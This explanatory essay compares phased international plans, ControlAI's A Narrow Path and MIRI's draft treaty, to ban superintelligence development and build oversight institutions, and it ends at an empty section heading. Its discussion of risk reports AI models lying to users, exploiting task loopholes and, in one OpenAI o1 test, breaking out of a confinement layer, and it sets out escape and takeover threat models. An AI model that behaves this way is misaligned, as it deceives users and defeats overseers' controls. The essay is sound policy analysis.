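# Phased international plans to halt dangerous AI development and build lasting oversight

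## The three-phase plan and the danger it is meant to prevent

A phased halt is a plan for dealing with artificial intelligence (AI) that people could not control. States would first stop anyone from developing such AI, then build international institutions strong enough to maintain the halt, and only then do the research that might let development resume safely. People would keep using today's safe AI in the meantime. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is the fullest version of the plan. It was presented in October 2024 for ControlAI, a campaign group that Andrea Miotti founded and directs (the other two names are forum handles). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains the most detailed treaty text for the halt itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute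 (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, which published it in November 2025.

### Superintelligence, compute and alignment

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at about human level across those tasks. Definitions of ASI vary, which matters for a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) counts AI as superintelligent once it exceeds human performance in "most or all domains", so a system could qualify while still doing many things worse than people. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* uses a far more demanding definition, systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

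Training produces an AI model through an automated process that adjusts its weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, which happens each time somebody asks it a question or gives it a task. A halt can therefore stop new training and still let people use existing models.

Both activities need compute, the processing power of specialised chips. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number used measures the size of a training run. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 30 models had passed that mark by 2025. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the capacity of a chip or a data centre. The plans rely on compute because chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and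 count. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti called compute a very good proxy for an AI system's power, but an imperfect one because better algorithms can get more out of the same chips.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers or users intend. This is difficult because training sets the model's weights, and engineers can't edit them afterwards to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Developers mostly shape a model by responding to its outward behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Miotti compared this to using candy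 and a stick to train an animal you don't really understand. The animal's behaviour improves, but the trainer learns little about what is going on inside it.

### The premise, and who disputes it

Both groups start from the premise that nobody can yet control AI much more capable than people, so whichever country or company builds it first endangers everyone, including itself. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* argues that whoever "wins" the race "simply hands control to the AI itself".

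Scher and colleagues describe two ways that losing control of AI could lead to extinction. The AI might act against people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or it might pursue a goal unrelated to human survival and wipe people out as a side effect. They also list harms that people could cause with AI, such as biological attacks, mass surveillance and rapid automation that destabilises economies. They think humanity would probably survive those, which is why loss of control is their main reason for a halt.

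The evidence that control is lacking comes from models much weaker than superintelligence. Despite developers' best efforts, users can still talk leading models into producing forbidden output, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Miotti gives the example of a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer-security puzzle that was broken. The model gained access to the machine hosting the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. By Miotti's own account, it broke out of only one layer of its confinement and never left the server. It was also doing the task OpenAI had set, so the episode is weak evidence of any drive to escape, but better evidence that a capable system may breach a boundary that blocks its task.

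Models have advanced a long way since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has grown rapidly, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. No model yet beats people at every cognitive task, but Scher and colleagues worry about an earlier point, when AI can do AI research by itself. They argue that it could then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The independent forecasts they cite put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033.

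Expert estimates of the danger run from under 10% to near certainty. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said 20% that year, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%. MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. These figures are judgements, because nobody has a method for calculating them. They also don't all measure the same thing, since Amodei meant a civilisation-scale disaster, which need not mean extinction. Many of them date from 2023.

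Scher and colleagues, however, argue for a halt on the basis of a 10% risk, so their case does not depend on the higher estimates. They point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Someone who accepts the 10% figure and still opposes a halt has to argue that it would fail, that its drawbacks would be too great, or that a less drastic measure would be enough.

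Many doubters make the last of these arguments. Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti for the Future of Life Institute, observed that ChatGPT already seems fairly helpful and aligned, and asked why that wouldn't continue. Miotti answered that companies are moving from chatbots to agents, which act in the world on their own, and that the companies themselves don't expect training on human feedback to work for superintelligence. A more ambitious idea is to have early AI systems do the alignment research for later ones. OpenAI has disbanded its team working towards this, but Anthropic still has one. Scher and colleagues concede that the idea might work if the people pursuing it were much more cautious than today's AI industry. They object that the first AI systems to do this research may themselves be misaligned, and that systems capable enough to solve the problem are also more dangerous to build.

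The central question seems to be whether better methods will arrive in time. The failures of current models show that current methods are unreliable, but they can't settle this question, and the optimists can't settle it either.

Others share the fear but want a slower approach instead of a prohibition. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed in July 2026 to spread the arrival of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda published the same month, has a section on assessing the risk of losing control.

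Governments have started to discuss the danger but have not yet banned superintelligence. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to build it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but wrote that the situation is urgent and requires practical solutions. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a similar ban proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers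 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

### Where the plans came from

Miotti's first proposals date from the autumn of 2023, when he worked at the AI company Conjecture and Britain was preparing to host an international summit on AI safety. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single multinational laboratory with the sole right to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else. They said they were not addressing whether this moratorium was politically feasible.

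In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposed combining the laboratory with a worldwide cap on training compute and a rule that companies must prove their most dangerous experiments safe before running them. He was arguing against the voluntary policies that AI companies had begun to adopt, under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and holds back if it finds them. Miotti objected that these policies presume a system is safe until an auditor shows otherwise, whereas high-risk industries normally require the builder to prove safety. He also pointed out that companies could drop their commitments if they thought a competitor was being reckless.

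The draft treaty on the compute cap followed in November. (The bibliography of *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists Akash Wasil as a co-author of this draft and of *Taking control*.) Miotti borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Signatories would ban AI above an agreed amount of training compute and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. The agency would also study how to control powerful AI, and could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft already had the order of the later three-phase plan, with a ban first, then an institution, then the research that might end the ban. *A Narrow Path* spread these steps over many years, added national law at the start, and kept the multinational laboratory as one of the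 international bodies.

MIRI, which has a bleaker view of the odds, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that is closer to something diplomats could negotiate over. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states bound by fifteen articles, each with notes on its precedents in arms control and other law. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, so they sketch a gradual route, which MIRI's new summary of the agreement in May 2026 describes in some detail. The two powers would begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips, and would work up to binding limits. The notes to a different draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead recommend against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the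 situation is already out of hand.

ControlAI meanwhile turned to lobbying. It aims to win national laws first and use them to build pressure for a treaty. It reports that more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those it had briefed, backed its campaign within three months. It also published the September 2026 letter in which the 70-odd lawmakers asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Later that month Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

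### The three phases

*A Narrow Path* starts from the assumption that AI carries a risk of extinction, and proposes a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable. Miotti and colleagues added that states should coordinate the response, because one that a single state imposed on the rest would bring its own dangers. In the interview, Miotti said that the alternative to cooperation is war, and that forcing a nuclear power to stop is "quite tricky".

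*A Narrow Path* makes most of its case for the danger in the introduction, since the plan itself assumes it. An early reader commenting on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, found the introduction thinly sourced. The reader checked four of its factual claims and accepted two. Of the other two, the claim that people can already create AI to "rival humanity" rested on an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test in early 2023, and the claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars had no source. A second commenter disputed one of the accepted claims, that companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when", because the cited pieces use hedged phrases like "could arrive".

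The first reader thought both of the failed claims could well be true, judged the sourcing typical of advocacy, and had not yet checked the three phases. The point about ChatGPT is also dated, because anyone writing it in December 2026 would have much better evidence to cite. The complaint is still fair, though limited, because someone who doubts the premise won't find a careful argument for it in those opening pages.

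The first phase, numbered 0 and called Safety, consists of laws, policies and new institutions that countries would adopt at home immediately. They are meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the number is a "forcing function". It made him and his co-authors ask whether their combined measures would hold for that long. He also thinks governments need about that much time, though some people who know how slowly institutions get built tell him it may be too little. The 20 years are therefore not based on an estimate of how hard alignment is. They also have to include the time needed to build the international institutions and lay the scientific groundwork. In the meantime, Miotti said, AI short of superintelligence would automate the vast majority of labour at current rates.

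Phase 1, Stability, moves to the international level. It is meant to keep the national measures from collapsing because states compete with each other, or because a government or private group continues development in secret. Miotti models this phase on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world.

Phase 2 is called Flourishing, though "research phase" describes its content better. With superintelligence blocked and a stable system in place, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and predict what an AI system will be able to do before anyone builds it, much as engineers calculate the load on a bridge. The goal is what the plan calls transformative AI under human control, which Miotti explicitly distinguished from superintelligence. MIRI's draft, by contrast, sets no fixed term and leaves open that people will eventually build superintelligence.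 Its halt would last until doing so is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades.

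## Why the halt comes before the institutions and the research

Each later phase of *A Narrow Path* depends on the one before it. First, national bans and licences halt dangerous AI development, for about 20 years if they work. International institutions then make the halt more likely to last, because governments that can check on each other have less reason to fear a secret project abroad. The research phase uses that time to learn how to build powerful AI that people can control.

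Without the halt, diplomats and scientists would have to finish their work before AI companies built a system that nobody can control, because an inspection agency would be little use after that. Without the institutions, national bans would last only as long as each government trusted its rivals to keep theirs. And if states neglected the research, they would reach the end of the 20 years knowing no more about how to control AI than they do now, and could only extend the ban or gamble on resuming development without that knowledge.

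The numbered phases can overlap. Scientists can study the alignment of existing models from the first day without breaking any ban, but the planners insist that development stop before the other work is complete.

### Research first

AI companies already follow something close to this order, building more capable models while they try to work out alignment. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an early version of MIRI's treaty, Scher (2025) objected that this leaves too little time. If US companies race to stay ahead of China, they might have a couple of months to solve every safety problem that matters, because a company can pause for safety work only for as long as its lead over the next developer lasts.

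A practical argument against halting first is that researchers learn about a system by working on it, and a halt would leave them with models that may behave quite differently from the ones they worry about. The halt doesn't solve that problem, but it does mean early mistakes happen on weaker models.

### Institutions first, and MIRI's six stages

Under the 2023 draft treaty by Miotti, the ban would start before the agency meant to enforce it existed. Arms control has usually gone the other way, with rivals building confidence through modest agreements before they accept large ones. Scher and colleagues cite that history when they describe how the United States and China might arrive at MIRI's agreement in six stages:

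1. **Transparency.** The two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. Both countries promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or elections. They begin tracking chips and fund early work on verification, the means of checking that the other side complies.
2. **Communication.** Senior officials get secure channels to each other. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where the data centres are, without handing over weights or algorithms. Each also gives notice of major training runs.
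3. **Commitments.** The two powers lead negotiations on limits to training, chips and research, and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. **The full agreement.** The limits take effect, and dangerous development halts.
5. **Solving the problems.** States put their resources into alignment and into preventing misuse, economic and geopolitical upheaval, and concentrations of power.
6. **Safe implementation.** The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence, keeping its safety and coordination mechanisms in place.

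MIRI's plan thus spends three stages building trust before anyone has to stop, whereas *A Narrow Path* starts with the bans. It can do so because its first steps are laws that a government can pass alone. MIRI's plan starts with two rivals, and neither is likely to stop unless it can see the other stopping.

MIRI's route is hard to reconcile with its own warnings about delay, because its stages have no dates and the AI companies would keep working during the first three. However, a halt would need much of the early work, since inspectors can't monitor chips that nobody has located. Scher and colleagues also call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and list measures that governments could begin at once, including hotlines between US and Chinese officials and research on chips that can report how people are using them.

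Still, three stages of diplomacy could easily take longer than the companies need. In that case, building the institutions first works only if AI progress slows for some other reason.

### Stopping later

Scher compared waiting for warning signs to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer, and would do better to brake. The case for waiting is that the world gives up nothing if the danger turns out to be exaggerated, and that if the danger is real, a frightening incident might create the political will that a halt lacks today.

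The comparison depends on MIRI's claim that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. That still seems true in late 2026. Even a finished model is hard to judge. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, beat leading US models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see. It did much worse than the best US models at hacking. Anyone who had judged its hacking ability from the coding result would have overestimated it, and the same method could underestimate another model.

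MIRI also argues that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model. If a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require much more invasive checks on what people do with their chips. The same applies to a model that can do a large part of AI research, since it might find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. This seems to defeat the case for simply waiting for the clearest warning sign, because that sign would be a dangerous model that already exists.

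In August 2025, Scher said that to his knowledge nobody had yet trained one. That is harder to say now, at least about misuse. The British and American governments' testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attack a simulated corporate network in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack, and it completed every step in one of ten attempts. The two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

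The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately built way in, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended systems. But Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The Decoder quotes the British institute's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

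None of this amounts to a model that could escape human control, which is the danger MIRI cares about most. Scher's remark probably still holds for that danger, although AI now does enough AI research to make the margin uncertain.

Chips have been spreading too. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so producing many new monitored ones doesn't reduce it. Some chips have already gone where the US government did not want them, and tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list smuggled compute among the sources of China's AI capabilities.

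MIRI's remaining worry was that governments would build large secret facilities once they understood how superintelligence could affect their power. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that such facilities probably didn't exist. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether that is still true.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. A year later, a ban on new training would leave capable hacking models in circulation, which makes a halt less effective than it would have been and further delay more harmful.

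People who favour waiting can reply that Kimi K3 is exactly the kind of warning they had in mind, and that it arrived well short of catastrophe. That is reassuring only if governments have time to react between the first models that do serious harm and the first that nobody can control. They would have time if the gap were many years, but not if AI that automates its own development shortened it to months. Nobody can measure the gap in advance, and the case for waiting depends on it being long.

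### How much time a partial pause would buy

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's frontier, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

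The first estimate has held up fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

Axios reported that Kimi K3 had erased the lead of six to 12 months that US officials and AI executives had taken comfort in, but the model's results on the hacking tests are evidence against that. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. In another test, on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did so about 20 times on average.

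Reports from the autumn differ on whether the gap is shrinking or likely to grow. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, but a percentage difference in performance doesn't translate into months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). Six months is still a reasonable rough estimate of the gap.

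tilmanr and Schaeffer argue, however, that what matters is how the gap would change if the United States slowed down, rather than its current size. They separate the capabilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by Anthropic. If much of China's progress comes through these channels, Chinese developers could use existing US models to reach the frontier roughly on schedule, but would then slow down because they would have no better models to copy.

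They would also have far fewer chips. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A US pause might therefore delay superintelligence by more than six months. The delay could also be shorter than that, because a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead might put much more money into the effort.

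The estimate of a couple of years for a joint US-China pause now looks less reliable. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The British institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A developer in a third country could start from one of these models and skip much of the work of catching up. It would still need many chips and skilled people to go further, but the estimate of a couple of years seems to assume that it would start further behind.

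This limits what one country can achieve by beginning the safety phase alone. A US ban would delay dangerous AI by months, perhaps by a year or more if China depends heavily on American models. The 20-year delay in *A Narrow Path* requires the other leading countries to pass similar bans at nearly the same time.

### Defection from the first day

*A Narrow Path* leaves the problem of rival states mainly to its second phase. Critics of this order object that a country bears the burdens of a halt, and has reasons to cheat, from the day it stops. A reviewer praised *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*, an entry in a June 2025 event where participants looked for flaws in the plan, for pointing out how little incentive states have to join the treaty system as Phase 0 describes it. The entry offers its own recommendations but concedes that even these wouldn't guarantee 20 years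 without superintelligence.

The incentive to comply may also weaken with time. A country that depends on foreign chips risks losing its supply if it breaks the agreement, but that threat will deter it much less once it can make enough good chips at home. A plan that waits several years to deal with defection could therefore miss the period when defection is easiest to prevent.

Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If so, a state that cheats harms itself, and the main task is to make its leaders see this. This is a good argument for people who already accept the danger, but a government that thinks superintelligence would be controllable has a strong reason to want to build it first.

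MIRI's draft offers a better answer by making enforcement part of the agreement that creates the halt, so that the penalties and the limits would take effect on the same day. Members could sanction anyone developing superintelligence, restrict their assets and deny them visas, whether or not the offender had signed. If those measures failed, the draft would permit narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. MIRI notes that members wouldn't have to act against outsiders themselves, but would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by others.

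This answers the objection for MIRI's plan, but it postpones the halt until the major powers have agreed on how to enforce it. *A Narrow Path* would stop development sooner in any country that adopted it, but would offer less protection against countries that didn't. Its supporters could add some of that protection by attaching trade penalties to the first national laws. The international phase would then effectively begin on the first day, however, and the two phases would no longer be clearly separate.

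### Decades, or something shorter

Neither group claims to know how long alignment will take. Scher and colleagues argue that this ignorance is a reason to prepare for a long halt, because a halt planned to last decades can end early if the problem turns out to be easy. They concede that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they don't think anyone can be confident that it would be enough.

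They add that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would want years to deal with mass unemployment and other harms. This is a weaker reason for a halt lasting decades. Societies have adapted to other disruptive technologies while still developing them, and someone who worries only about jobs could reasonably prefer regulation to prohibition.

A five-year halt would lapse by default, so if alignment proved difficult, governments would need a fresh agreement just as companies were preparing to resume. MIRI's agreement would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Loosening it would require consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place after the other thought it safe to end. This protects against ending the halt too soon, but one country could also prolong it to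 hold the other back.

A long halt also has greater downsides. People go without whatever benefits more advanced AI would have brought, and a secret project has more years in which it might succeed. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders might one day have to weigh the chance of a covert project building superintelligence against the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If that chance grows each year, at some point extending the halt makes the world less safe.

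*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 proposal by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors, makes the most developed case for a shorter delay. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Kokotajlo told Axios that delay gives society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

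*Plan A* has much in common with MIRI's plan, including the verified deal between the two leading powers. But AI keeps advancing under *Plan A*, fast enough that Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth "roughly doubling every year". People would get many of the benefits sooner, and safety researchers could test their methods on stronger models as they appeared. However, somebody would have to judge correctly, again and again over ten years, which next step was still safe. MIRI argues for a halt on the grounds that nobody can do this yet. If researchers learned to predict what a model could do before training it, the argument for halting for decades would be much weaker, and a slower, supervised advance would look much more reasonable.

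## The safety phase: national bans, licences and regulators

In the safety phase, national laws would impose four prohibitions on AI of any size and require licences for the large-scale training and computing that stayed legal. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief for legislators, summarises the scheme. The AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023 would enforce these laws. They are now research and testing bodies, and ControlAI wants to turn them into independent regulators that can refuse permission.

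### No superintelligent AI

The main prohibition is on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, but a regulator would have trouble telling when a developer had broken it. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said that nobody has a yardstick for intelligence, so people can only guess whether a model is at the level of a cat, a dog or a human. The brief relies instead on compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence. But models improve unevenly across tasks, as Kimi K3's very different results in web design and hacking showed, so the verdict on a model would depend heavily on which tasks the regulator chose.

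Legislative drafts use other definitions. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written for Britain, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously harm national security because it can disable, evade or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. An AI that was good only at hacking might therefore count, and outperforming every living scientist would not be enough unless the system could also threaten these institutions.

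The US bill sets a lower bar for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Greg Casar, its sponsor in the House of Representatives, applies the term to AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence, so the bill bans rather more than its title suggests, though a low bar makes sense for anyone who wants a safety margin. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

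To avoid the measurement problem, ControlAI's British draft uses four "precursor skills" as warning signs: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, each without meaningful human direction. A regulator can test for at least some of these, as the British institute already does for hacking.

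However, models often get better at these skills as they improve generally. If a developer's work materially improved one of them, the draft would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or took it unreasonably. Even so, few companies could train a better general model in Britain without worrying about prosecution, so in practice the draft would also deter work on models well short of superintelligence.

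### No AI without a safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system will not cause a specified harm. Under ControlAI's proposal, developers could neither build nor release "unbounded" AI, which is AI without a safety case covering its dangerous capabilities. Miotti borrows the idea from engineering. The designers of an aircraft or a nuclear plant work out how it could fail before anyone builds it, but people may still be discovering an AI model's abilities a year after its developer tested it.

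Developers can easily argue that a narrow system is bounded. A network that has learned only from cancer scans, and has no means of running code, won't hack anything. AlphaFold can output only protein structures. Docker suggested that "unbounded" might mean "general", but Miotti thinks developers could bound a general model too. They might show, for instance, that its training data contained no chemistry and that it hadn't learned any from the other data. He admitted that nobody has yet bounded a general system.

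The developer would carry the burden of proof, and the regulator would have to judge an argument as well as test results. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, announced that it now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release, but OpenAI is judging its own models. An outside regulator who demanded firm proof about every dangerous ability would probably have to refuse all of today's leading general models, while one who accepted weaker evidence would let through systems that ControlAI considers unbounded. The scope of this prohibition therefore depends almost entirely on the standard of proof, which the brief does not specify.

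### No AI that can leave its environment

Under Miotti's proposal, AI systems must not be able to escape the environment their developers assign them, or access outside systems and networks. Miotti thinks the other safeguards depend on this one, since limits on a system are useless if it can escape the environment where they apply. He wants outside inspectors, not companies, to decide what counts as a breakout. A developer that found this ability in a model would have to remove or constrain the ability, or give up the model if it could do neither.

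More surprisingly, the ban can apply even to access the developer has authorised, if the regulator judges its degree or scope unsafe. AI agents are useful largely because they can browse the web and run commands on people's computers. Docker raised the case of a hedge fund that gives a trading model wide access to its systems, and asked whether companies wouldn't guard against accidents in their own interest. Miotti replied that wide access also has short-term benefits, and that competition can push even well-meaning companies into taking risks. He is probably right about the incentive. But the rule barely indicates how much access is too much, so a regulator could use it to forbid a few reckless arrangements or to take most agents off the market.

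### No AI improving AI

The remaining prohibition is on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. ControlAI fears recursive self-improvement, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes as a compounding loop in which a system improves its own design or training and the improved version then makes further improvements. Miotti argued that people could not keep up with improvements made at machine speed, and that the improved systems could break through any limits set for them.

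*A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI from having "a major role" in AI research or development. A programmer could let an AI tool write a trivial function or correct typos, but could not have a language model optimise its own parameters. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) finds most of the plan's conditions reasonable but objects to this one because the boundary is too vague. Programmers often let an AI draft a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves, only more slowly, and it isn't clear how much extra speed makes the help "major". The critique concludes that the rule will be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful, and that AI companies will fight it because it interferes with their basic work. It prefers less burdensome rules built around control evaluations, which test whether a developer could contain a model that was trying to cause harm.

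The policy is narrower than the slogan "no AIs improving AIs" suggests, because it applies only to "found systems" that improve other found systems. Miotti and his co-authors use the term for systems produced by mathematical optimisation, such as ChatGPT's weights, rather than written line by line like ordinary software. Miotti's clear example of a banned use was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. Using AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers would be allowed, and so would Nvidia's use of AI in chip design. Courts would decide the cases in between.

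Critics answered that the rule is still onerous because nearly every useful AI system today is a found system. The definition does spare most of the economy, since a bank could still have AI rewrite its payroll software. It spares AI companies very little, but the rule is aimed at them.

ControlAI's later British draft has a more exact test. It would ban efforts to automate AI research in which the AI acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the aims, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each major stage. The draft also covers the design of specialised AI hardware, which Miotti had exempted in 2024. A regulator could apply the autonomy test more easily than "a major role", because it could check whether a company has a record of the approval. But an engineer who approved an AI's proposals without properly reviewing them might satisfy the test,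 because the draft discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement only when it defines the precursor skills.

Anthropic's figures indicate what the rule would now stop. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing a securities filing, reported that engineers at the company were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

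Much of this would be illegal under the "major role" test. Under the British draft, the 90% would matter less than the 26%, because an AI can write nearly all the code for a design that a person chose. The legality of the work Claude led would depend on whether its supervisors approved each stage beforehand or only looked at the results. The numbers are rough guides at best, because some of the code presumably has nothing to do with training models, more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, and Anthropic based the 26% on ratings from its own models.

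Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like the beginning of the loop that the prohibition is meant to prevent. The danger of an accidental explosion in capabilities, which the 2024 critique fairly described as controversial, is now harder to dismiss. The ban would also be more disruptive now, since a company that obeyed it would have to give much of this work back to people.

The figures also weaken the objection that a regulator couldn't tell which work was done by people and which by a model. Anthropic evidently keeps good enough records to estimate its model's share, and an inspector could ask to see them. But companies would be less forthcoming once their managers could go to prison for what they disclosed.

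### The three licences

ControlAI would require licences at three points in the making and use of large models:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train | A detailed plan for managing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves too dangerous |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers' identities |
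| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Compliance with safety rules after any changes, with automatic approval if capabilities don't rise significantly |

The compute licence covers much smaller facilities than the training licence. A data centre running at the compute threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a little over three years to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The low compute threshold would help to catch a developer who spread a large training run over several sites, but it would also cover many operators who could never train a leading model on their own. Either threshold may be a poor measure of danger, and both become worse measures as better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute.

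Under the application licence in ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a version of the plan for the US government, developers would declare the purpose and sector of each application. Otherwise a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use. Automatic approval would save most small firms from a long wait, but the regulator would then depend on applicants to notice and admit that their changes had made a model more capable.

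### The regulator's powers

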